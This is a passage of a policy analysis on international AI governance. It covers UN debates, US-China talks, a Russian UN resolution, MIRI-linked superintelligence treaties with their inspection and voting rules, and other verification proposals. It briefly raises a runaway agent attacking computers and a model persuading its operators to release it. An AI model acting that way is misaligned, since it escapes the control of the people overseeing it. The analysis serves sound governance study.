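France used its Security Council presidency that month to call a ministerial briefing. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to misuse. Accepting that argument would bring the Council closer to calling AI a threat to peace, which it would have to do before ordering a state to admit inspectors.

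Ministers first heard from Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, and from the heads of three companies. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei, whose company inspectors would visit, was therefore asking for more international checking than his own government would accept.

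Kratsios told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structures" (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). He said American representatives would make laws for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). He still favoured international cooperation to share good practice.

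This position is consistent, but it leaves other countries exposed to models they cannot inspect. A model trained in California can break into a computer in Canberra, and Australian law gives Australian officials no access to the laboratory that trained it. The US government had also just asked two developers to withhold new models from Britain's testers, so countries that build the national expertise Kratsios recommended may have nothing to examine.

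China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and said technology companies should submit to legal regulation and public oversight. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, under a broadly agreed framework, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Fu also invited states to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body China initiated in Shanghai.

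In these reports, Fu did not offer anyone access to a Chinese developer, although the Chinese position sounds much friendlier to an international body than the American one. On 24 November he told the Council that China opposed any use of technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). He was probably thinking of American power, but a government could use much the same words to turn inspectors away.

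Russia's delegate was more explicit, saying that each state should decide its own controls on AI and that international dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Both the American and Russian positions leave the control of AI to national governments.

*AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) shows France openly disagreeing with the American preference for national rules, and Britain disagreeing more politely. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave public safety to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

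### The US-China dialogue

The two main host states also dealt with each other directly. Before their September summit, Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, said the meeting might produce narrow guardrails on the spread of algorithms, on nuclear weapons systems and on human oversight of military command. He also ruled out putting a "throttle" on American innovators, according to Yeni Şafak's *US envoy warns against AI 'throttle' amid China rivalry*.

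President Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. The next day the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump had announced at the UN that week that he wanted to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the dialogue's name reflects this. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

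The agreement is evidence that Washington does not object to every international arrangement on AI. It accepted one in which no third state has a vote and neither side inspects the other. An incident channel could still be useful in a crisis, for example if a runaway agent in one country attacked computers in the other and the attack looked deliberate. But each government would have to trust what the other reported about its own companies, and inspectors exist mainly to make that trust unnecessary.

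### The Russian draft of November 2026

On 24 November the Second Committee, in which all UN members discuss economic matters, voted on a Russian draft in support of the panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft affirms the UN's central role in discussing AI and calls for respect for human rights at every stage of an AI system's use (72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026)). It also opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI, seeks wider access for developing nations, and excludes military uses (Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026)).

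The UN committee approved the Russian resolution on regulating AI by 79 votes to 57. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) reports that Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran, Qatar and China were among the supporters. Mexico voted yes but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

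*UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the objections to the draft. The United States said it favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland were among the countries that voted no.

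CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) quotes the reply of Russia's delegate, Dmitry Chumakov, that the draft duplicated nothing and that Western governments were using "various tricks" to put off important decisions. Some of the procedural objections may have hidden a dislike of sharing technology. But Russia had told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI should rest on consensus, and two months later it pushed through its own text despite 57 votes against it.

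Reports disagree on the abstentions. Russian outlets give 42. EconoTimes, which cites the UN's press release, gives 47. The higher figure looks more likely, because it brings the total to 183 members, the same as in another vote the committee took at that session. It makes no difference to the result, since the Assembly and its committees count only yes and no votes. Other rules would have changed the outcome in November but not in February:

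| If the rule required | Panel members, February (117 yes) | Russian draft, November (79 yes) |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of yes and no votes (the actual rule) | 60 needed: passes | 69 needed: passes |
| Two-thirds of yes and no votes | 80 needed: passes | 91 needed: fails |
| More than half, with abstentions counted | 61 needed: passes | 90 or 92 needed: fails |
| More than half of all 193 members | 97 needed: passes | 97 needed: fails |

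A resolution that proposed inspections because AI endangers security might need a two-thirds majority in the full Assembly. The UN Charter requires two-thirds of members present and voting for important questions, which include recommendations on international peace and security. A coalition the size of November's could not pass the resolution under that rule.

The Assembly's plenary, which has the same members as the committee, was due to take up the Russian draft in December. News reports up to 4 December recorded no plenary vote.

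### From votes on the UN to consent to inspectors

The November vote is a poor guide to which states would accept inspectors. Norway voted against the Russian draft, although its prime minister had helped launch the call for an institution that could carry out verification. North Korea, which has expelled nuclear inspectors, co-sponsored the draft, and Iran, which keeps them out of its bombed plants, voted for it. Governments were voting on the draft's wording, timing and sponsor, as well as on access to technology.

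February's vote is a clearer measure because states voted only on whether the panel should start work. But the 117 supporters gave up nothing by voting yes, and few of them would ever host an AI inspection. The support of 115 such governments would not get inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

Past votes are uneven evidence of how the United States and China, the two states that would have to open their laboratories, would vote on an inspection body. The United States has voted against a body with no inspection powers, so it would presumably oppose a stronger one under the Assembly. Part of its objection is to the Assembly itself, where it has one vote out of 193 and lost by 117 to two. A council with guaranteed seats or weighted votes might meet that objection, but no voting rule would satisfy Kratsios's broader claim that only national governments should regulate AI.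 China has voted for a UN role each time, but it has not yet had to vote on a text that would send foreign inspectors into its own companies.

At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree by 2027 on a framework for managing AI risks, with "independent, credible oversight", according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the agreement.

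In a video message to the same summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they could sell in a market. Each government would apply this condition at its own border without waiting for a UN vote, much like the restrictions that follow a bad aviation audit. It would put pressure on American and Chinese developers only if enough large markets adopted it.

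## Two draft treaties on superintelligence with different voting rules

The 22 leaders who called for AI verification in September 2026 did not say who would send inspectors or who could stop them. Two draft treaties linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, specify both. Neither is a government proposal. Both would forbid states to build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every mental task) or to let anyone under their laws build it. The drafts give inspectors similar powers, but one lets a majority of a 15-member council order a short-notice inspection, while the other requires the United States and China to agree.

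The older draft accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in September 2025. It appears on the book's website as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with a warning that the drafters are "not well-versed in international law". Two months later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) kept most of the draft's articles but replaced its council in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They have since revised their paper, and the provisions described below come from a version available in May 2026.

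### What inspectors would check

Both drafts would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller ones without approval. A separate limit of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of existing models. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. The ban would therefore stop frontier developers from training new models at their usual scale, but they could keep running existing ones.

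Inspectors would enforce these limits mainly by watching chips. Each state has 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, into declared facilities. It must update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed, would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner just under the limit could therefore evade the approval rule easily, but would take much longer to break the ban.

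Inspection of declared sites is continuous and needs no council vote. The methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power-use readings, and repeat runs of the work an operator has declared. If these checks cannot show that the chips are doing permitted work, the operator must switch the chips off. The IAEA's Board has no equivalent power to close a nuclear plant. Both drafts allow lighter checks at sites that matter to national security. Scher and colleagues concede that other states may find this unfair.

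Both drafts also restrict research that would make superintelligence easier to build and provide for auditors inside organisations. The book draft would place them in "selected high-risk organizations", such as former AI laboratories. These auditors would come from the international body, unlike the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have offered to admit. The body could also interview researchers and monitor their employment and whereabouts. Scher and colleagues think such tracking is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. This tracking is probably the most intrusive power in either draft, since it would extend to private individuals outside their workplaces.

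### A council of 15 and a council of two

The book draft's *Article III* sets up an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, a council and a secretariat. The Security Council's five permanent members have guaranteed seats on the council but no veto. The paper's smaller structure has a council and a technical body that does the secretariat's work.

| | Book draft | Paper |
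|---|---|---|
| Council | Five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first; others may join |
| Usual voting rule | Majority, one vote each | Consensus |
| Veto | None | Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions |
| Challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| States outside the council | Elect council members and adopt the budget | May join debates if the council invites them |
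| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | The agency approves, and 30 days' silence counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| Information on declared runs | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation | Goes to the American and Chinese governments |

Scher and colleagues say the smaller council reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement can work without both, and neither will join one that ignores its interests. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to bring in nearly everyone else by offering access to chips and, where necessary, imposing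 sanctions.

They also value flexibility, because a council with few members needs fewer agreements to change the rules as the technology moves. They favor consensus partly because it would prevent either government from weakening the limits alone under short-term pressure. These two arguments conflict, since consensus would also let either government block tighter limits. The council may also grow, and each new member would have a veto.

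The design is consistent with Blake and Payton's finding that security bodies and small organisations both tend to require unanimity. The design also addresses part of the American objection to the UN. The Senate would be much less likely to approve a council on which 14 other states could outvote the United States.

Other states would have good reason to complain. An amendment takes effect once the council agrees on it, so two governments could rewrite the treaty for all the others. A state that disliked the result could leave only after 12 months' notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. A state that never joined could hardly buy AI chips, because sales to non-parties face a presumption of denial.

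Taiwan is another difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Approving a training run

The book draft requires a state to report a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it starts, and to hand over the training code. If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the run may start. The agency can extend this period any number of times if it gives notice, but the state can appeal to the director-general or the council against excessive delay.

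Under the paper, a run cannot proceed unless an inspector from each of the two governments is at the facility and approves it in writing. Either inspector can refuse or demand changes. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and they may not take data or storage devices away. Article IV provides no appeal against a refusal.

A French company would therefore need permission from the American and Chinese governments to train a medium-sized model in France, and the technical body would share what it learned with both. France would have no vote. American and Chinese companies would face the same rule, but their governments could retaliate against an unreasonable refusal by blocking the other country's training runs. The technical body can exempt safe uses, such as medical technology, though either council member can veto an exemption. In the book draft, exemptions need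 support from two-thirds of the council.

### The director-general's 30 days

Both drafts let the director-general immediately change the training limits, the size at which states must declare a cluster, and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting for the council would pose a security risk. A change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Suppose someone finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, and the director-general lowers the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations. Under the book draft, the council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus and, if it fails, decides by a majority of members present and voting. If all 15 members vote, the majority is eight, but if ten attend and seven abstain, two votes to one is enough. Under the paper's draft, either the United States or China could let the change lapse.

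The paper is unclear on whether a single council member could cancel the director-general's emergency change before the 30 days are up. A general clause gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, but the emergency clause mentions the veto only for the period after the 30 days. Neither version of Article III specifies whether the director-general may reissue a change that has lapsed. A director-general who could do so every month would have much more power than the drafts appear designed to allow.

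The director-general needs this power because the council might take weeks to agree while a dangerous run continued. But it also means a company could start a legal run and find it illegal the next day. Governments that fear a growing mandate would scrutinize the choice of director-general. The book draft requires a two-thirds majority to appoint or dismiss the director-general. The paper requires consensus, so one of the two governments could keep a director-general in office after the other had lost trust in them.

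### A suspected run at an American company: the book draft

Suppose China has evidence that an American company is training a model above the limit in an undeclared data centre. Inspectors would already be present at a declared site, so China would need no vote. For an undeclared site, the book draft's *Article X* requires a challenge inspection, with "approval by a majority of the Executive Council". No clause in Article III or Article X stops the accuser or the accused from voting, so both China and the United States can vote on the inspection.

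The number of votes that China needs depends on what the majority is a majority of:

| Base of the count | All 15 members present | Bare quorum of ten |
|---|---|---|
| All council members | 8 | 8 |
| Members present | 8 | 6 |
| Members present and voting | 8 if nobody abstains, fewer otherwise | 6 if nobody abstains, fewer otherwise |

The best reading is that a majority means eight votes in every case. Article X refers to a majority "of the Executive Council", and the draft uses "present and voting" only for the director-general's emergency changes. But Article III says simply that such votes "require a majority", so the threshold could be disputed. If seven of ten members present voted yes, the United States would say the request had failed by one vote, and China would say it had passed.

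Whether the council approved an inspection would depend as much on politics as on the number of votes required. If Russia sided with China, and Britain and France with the United States, China would need six of the ten elected members to vote to inspect an American company, while the United States would need only five to inspect a Chinese one. Opponents could also block a vote by staying away. The council cannot meet with fewer than ten members, so six absent governments could prevent a vote that the other nine would win.

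Once the council approves an inspection, the United States has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave. Both drafts adapt this precaution from chemical challenge inspections, but it works less well at a data centre, because the company could send the trained model out over a cable. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 28 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations. Article X gives the council no deadline for its vote, so the team might arrive after the run had finished. It would probably still find the chips, since such a large cluster is difficult to move unseen.

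The United States could also obstruct an inspection when inspectors are chosen, because both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve them. The agency is to keep lists of acceptable inspectors, which should prevent most disputes, but the article has no rule for a host that approves nobody. American courts could also delay an inspection. If the Senate insisted on a criminal search warrant, as it did for chemical challenge inspections, a judge would have one day to decide.

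Each party can also receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year on its territory, a limit the council can change by majority vote. This is generous compared with the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no challenge inspection has ever taken place, but it still protects a host from harassment.

If the United States refused after the vote, it would at least be clearly breaching the treaty. The council could then decide by majority that the United States had violated the treaty, demand that it surrender hardware, and call for sanctions. North Korea was in a similar position in 1993 after it rejected a special inspection that the IAEA's Board had endorsed.

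### The same suspicion under the paper

Under Article X of the paper, a challenge inspection "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council", and under Article III a proposal fails if the members cannot reach consensus. If China is in favour and the United States is against, there is no inspection. Neither article excludes a council member under suspicion from the decision, so a suspected state that sits on the council can veto its own inspection.

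A government without a seat has no such protection. If the United States and China both suspect a company in India, they can order India to open the company's site within 24 hours.

Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model and, like the Convention, let any party ask for an inspection at short notice. But under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless a vote stops it, whereas their draft requires a unanimous vote to start one. The Convention also excludes the accuser and the accused from the vote, but copying that rule would leave a council of two with no voters. Excluding only the accused would let each government inspect the other whenever it chose, up to the annual limit of 20. That would resemble New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, which allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at declared sites without a vote.

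Several other articles let governments check on one another without the council, so the veto might matter less if one of them gave access to the hidden site. Under Article V, parties "may conduct challenge inspections", but only as Article X describes, and Article X requires consensus. Article V also obliges states to give inspectors timely access to "relevant facilities" while they gather their chips into declared sites. China could argue that an undeclared data centre is a relevant facility. The argument is weak, because the same paragraph refers challenge inspections to Article X, where the consensus requirement would serve little purpose if any party could get in without it.

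The opening paragraph of Article X would not let China send inspectors into the site on its own authority. It says that parties conduct "monitoring, inspections, and verification" with their own capabilities, but it gives them no right to enter. The duty to admit a team within 24 hours arises only after the council has called for one. Another paragraph requires the United States and China each to run an independent verification effort, built on their intelligence services, and gives both everything the technical body learns. The parties also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote sensing. China could therefore photograph the site, measure its heat and listen to informers.

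Under the dispute procedure in Article XI, China could demand an explanation. The United States would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer did not satisfy China, the matter would go to the council, where the United States could block a finding against itself.

The remaining option is Article XII, on "Protective Actions", which lets any party take necessary and proportionate steps if there is credible evidence that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence. These steps can include sabotage by hacking and military strikes on facilities. The party does not need the council's approval, but except in emergencies it should try sanctions and similar measures first. The council reviews the action afterwards, apparently by consensus, so China could also block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

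The United States could thus lawfully veto a visit but would have no vote on an attack. Scher and colleagues want the threat to be explicit because they see deterrence as essential to the agreement. The threat would also give Washington a reason to admit inspectors voluntarily. An American government with nothing to hide would probably admit them, but one that wanted to protect a military secret might refuse for that reason alone, and China could not tell whether a refusal was hiding a secret of that kind or a treaty violation. The book draft grants the same power to attack, but it at least lets a majority send inspectors first.

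### Arguments against a halt, and the replies

Many people who would accept international inspection reject a halt. Scher and colleagues set out several arguments against a halt and reply to each. They also admit that the agreement has large drawbacks: it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, it would hurt industry and financial markets, and verification could leak secrets.

Some argue that a short pause, or none, would be enough because AI systems could soon help researchers make more powerful systems safe. OpenAI once had a team working towards this, and Anthropic still does. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may themselves be unsafe, and that relying entirely on this plan would be an "irresponsible gamble". These are good reasons to doubt the plan, but whether they justify stopping for decades depends on how likely a catastrophe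 is, and experts disagree widely about that. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at all tasks.

Others would rely on better defences, as societies do with most dangerous technologies. Critics reply that attackers may get new tools before defenders can use theirs, and that some weapons, possibly including biological ones, take far fewer resources to use than to stop. This is persuasive for particular weapons, but it is as good an argument for narrower controls as for a complete halt.

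One objection to the ban on research is that governments should not outlaw ideas. Scher and colleagues say they dislike the ban too, but they defend it with an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the 16 chips that anyone may keep unmonitored could then train it in a week. If the estimate is roughly right, limits on chips alone would not hold for long, and the treaty would depend heavily on policing researchers, whose work is harder to inspect than a data centre.

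Such policing raises the fear that the treaty would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because perhaps ten people or fewer could gain unrivalled power by controlling the first obedient superintelligence. This will not persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near, since they would see the treaty as imposing certain surveillance to prevent a speculative danger.

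In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that compliance would be difficult to verify. According to his paper, intelligence services can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find, and the limit is 16. To detect these smaller clusters, both drafts rely on sales records and on employees who report violations, to whom states must offer asylum. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most technical methods of verification needed years of further work, though physical access to data centres could often replace them. A suspicious government has more need of a challenge inspection when less can be verified remotely, which makes the veto in the paper's draft treaty a more serious defect.

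Scher and colleagues concede that neither main government wants such a treaty, and nothing in either government's statements at the UN in September 2026 suggests a change. MIRI replies that political will often looks absent until a crisis or a shift in public opinion creates it. That is a fair description of past cases, but it doesn't show whether or when governments will come to support this kind of treaty.

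The paper also describes a gradual route. The two governments would begin by promising not to use AI for attacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems, and by tracking chips at home. They would next set up secure communication channels, then give each other advance notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits and jointly test inspection methods. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps. None of them requires either country to stop developing AI.

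## Proposals to inspect developers while development continues

Six other proposals would let companies keep training larger models while someone checks either the companies or the governments that supervise them. Governments might accept these proposals more readily than a halt because they require less. But several of them need someone to judge whether a model is safe enough, and nobody yet has a reliable test for that, whereas inspectors under the MIRI drafts would mostly count chips and operations.

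### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would assess states. National regulators would license and inspect the companies, and the organisation would certify governments whose supervision of AI meets an international standard. Trade measures would give the certificate its force:

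1. The member states agree on minimum standards for supervising civilian AI.
2. The organisation assesses each state and grants or refuses a certificate.
3. Certified states ban imports from uncertified ones if AI went into making the goods.
4. They can also refuse to sell AI chips and other specialised inputs to uncertified states.

The organisation could make enforcing both trade bans a condition of certification. A government that kept trading with an uncertified state would then risk losing its own certificate, so the boycott could spread without a vote on each penalty. Assessors would enter a country with its government's consent, and each government would apply the bans under its own law.

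The United States has had a similar rule for shrimp since 1989. It bars imports from countries whose fishing rules do not protect sea turtles about as well as American rules do, and the State Department certifies the countries that qualify. Four Asian governments complained to the WTO. In 1998 its appeal judges accepted that such a ban could be lawful, but found that the United States had applied it unfairly, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some exporters and not with others. They approved a revised version in 2001. An import ban based on published standards and an international assessment would probably have a better chance of surviving such a challenge.

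An import ban is harder to enforce for AI than for shrimp, because customs officers cannot tell which model helped to design a washing machine or write the software inside it. As more industries use AI, the ban would also cover more of a country's exports. If the United States failed its assessment, Germany would very likely abandon the rule rather than stop buying a large share of American goods. The threat of a ban is more credible against a small state that hopes to attract developers with lax regulation.

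Trager and colleagues name ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets safety rules for ships, as models. These bodies make decisions in different ways, so following all three does not determine how members would vote on a certificate. FATF requires consensus to overturn a rating. If the same rule applied to AI certificates, a refusal would be very hard to reverse, and a certificate would affect far more trade than a FATF rating does.

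Under the International Maritime Organization's main treaty on safety at sea, governments adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority in committee. The amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. An AI organisation could use the same rule for objections, but count computing power instead of tonnage. The United States could then block any new standard alone, because it probably has more than half of the world's AI computing power.

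Certifying states would keep most company secrets within the country, because foreign assessors would study the regulator's work and seldom need to see a model. Covering only civilian AI also spares governments from opening military projects to assessors. But a government could move a risky project into its defence ministry, where no assessor would see it. Assessors who rely on a regulator's files may also miss what the regulator missed.

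### Chips as the reward

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also proposes certifying national regulation, but relies on chips alone for leverage. A state without a certificate from a new International AI Agency could not import advanced AI chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control.

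Belfield's path to the agency starts with existing institutions, the national safety institutes, which test frontier models and cooperate through their international network. Governments would then develop common safeguards at the AI summits they have held since 2023, and the agency would begin to monitor whether states apply them. It would try out inspections of data centres only in the fifth and last phase. Chip controls would develop in parallel, from a registry that gives each advanced chip its own number to random audits of who holds the chips. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades.

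If the agency copied the IAEA's Board, a simple majority could refuse a certificate. Governments that export chips would then apply the penalty under their own laws, without a further vote, so no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. But exporters can make exceptions for countries they favor. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports and decide by consensus, allowed nuclear trade with India, which had never signed the NPT and had tested nuclear weapons.

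Belfield partly answers the worry about what inspectors learn. An auditor could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the code or data on it. This would work for finding hidden training runs, but it cannot show whether a declared model is dangerous. For that, Belfield expects testers to need access to the model and perhaps to its weights.

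An agency that held test results and model weights from every developer would be a better target for spies than any single company, so it would need better security than the companies it inspects. Belfield cites a five-level scale of computer security from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs but not the most capable states.

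The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so the plan's offer of access to chips would attract China only if the United States was ready to relax those limits. Belfield also wants the United States and its allies to pool their frontier training in a joint project, and he leaves agreements with adversaries to its final phase. He argues that this would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by a single state or company. China could still see the agency as a way for the project's members to slow down a rival.

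The plan also assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous numbers of chips. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread training over many small sites.

### A forum in which companies vote

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank on technology and national security, doubts that the United States would ratify a treaty. SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* therefore describes a forum under the G20 that would agree on standards without making binding law or giving anyone the right to enter a company. Each country's regulators would decide whether to apply the standards. Officials would review one another's regulators, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), and SCSP expects investors to avoid countries with poor results.

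The full members would be the G20, any other state, such as the United Arab Emirates, that hosts a sufficiently large AI company, and the companies themselves. States would have twice as many votes in total as companies. Each state's votes would depend on how many qualifying companies it hosts, with a minimum of one vote.

Suppose 25 states and 20 companies join, and each company has one vote. Twelve of the companies are American, five are Chinese and three have their headquarters in three other countries.

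| Members | State votes | Company votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and its 12 companies | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| China and its 5 companies | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Three states with one company each | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Twenty states with no company | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| All members | 40 | 20 | 60 |

SCSP does not specify what majority a decision needs. Under a simple majority of all votes, 31 of 60, the American government and its companies would need only seven more votes to win a decision. Under a two-thirds rule, which requires 40, they could block any standard by themselves, while China and its companies could not. The weights also give a state more votes for having more companies. If one American developer split into two, the American side would gain about two votes even if no model had improved.

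SCSP wants the voting weights to keep governments dominant over business. It would add advisory committees of academics and civil society, and governments would pay most of the budget so companies could not buy influence. The main safeguard depends on governments and companies disagreeing. If the American government wanted the same light rules as its developers, the 24 votes would form one bloc. Companies would also help write the standards that officials use to judge the companies' own regulators.

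Unlike Belfield, SCSP would invite China at the start. It wants rules that cover most of the world economy, and it argues that even a deadlocked forum would help, because China would be less likely to gather other states around rival rules if it were a member. China has since initiated its own World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, so membership in the forum could no longer prevent that.

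### A binding convention for the two main host states

American law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that Washington and Beijing could accept binding limits out of self-interest, because mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each government. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that developers can work under constraints that others can verify and independently audit.

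Whether restraint is rational depends on how large a government thinks the danger is. In a simple hypothetical game, each of two governments either races or holds back. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race, neither gains a lead. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, which becomes more likely as more governments race. A government that races alone at a 5 per cent risk therefore expects 10 minus 5, or 5, compared with 0 if both hold back.

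| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Best reply to a rival that holds back | Best reply to a rival that races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Race (5 against 0) | Race (−10 against −15) |
| 15% | 20% | Hold back (0 against −5) | Race (−20 against −25) |
| 15% | 30% | Hold back (0 against −5) | Hold back (−25 against −30) |

In every row, both governments do better if both hold back than if both race. But at the lowest risk, each is tempted to cheat, so inspections help only if they lead to a penalty greater than the 5 it would gain by cheating. In the middle case, each government will hold back if it is confident that the other will too, and inspections can provide that confidence even without a penalty. At the highest risk, each government would hold back on its own, so inspections would be unnecessary.

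The argument for an inspectorate is therefore strongest for governments that consider the danger serious but still fear falling behind. It will not convince a government that puts the risk at 1 per cent, since racing alone would then bring an expected gain of 9. Better evidence about the risk might persuade such a government more than a better treaty would.

In an earlier article, *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan*, Martin and Kelly (2025) propose the legal outline of a narrow treaty on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI with general abilities that could far exceed those of humans. The treaty would regulate at least the conditions under which companies develop frontier models, and would require reporting and verification. It would exclude other uses of AI, so fewer interests would be at stake. The article mentions the IAEA as the most frequently cited model,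 but proposes no council, voting rule or specific penalty for a breach.

A treaty on the conditions under which AI research is done would be easier for inspectors to verify than a treaty on dangerous abilities. Martin and Kelly report that many people want risky AI research to take place on computers cut off from the internet, much as scientists handle deadly viruses in sealed laboratories. An inspector can check whether a computer has a network connection without judging how capable the model is. The rule would also address the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Martin and Kelly acknowledge the danger that a model could persuade its operators to release it, which the rule would not prevent.

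### What the suggested precedents would bring with them

Martin and Kelly suggest that governments could start with a general framework and add binding limits in a later protocol, as they did on climate change, or that the leading AI states could begin alone. For the second option, they cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Each of these treaties has different rules for making decisions.

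The members of the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule for most substantive matters, so they have decided these by consensus since the 1990s, which lets a few objectors hold up the rest. An AI convention that started with a framework and postponed the voting rule could easily end up the same way, because any state that benefits from consensus can block the change to majority voting.

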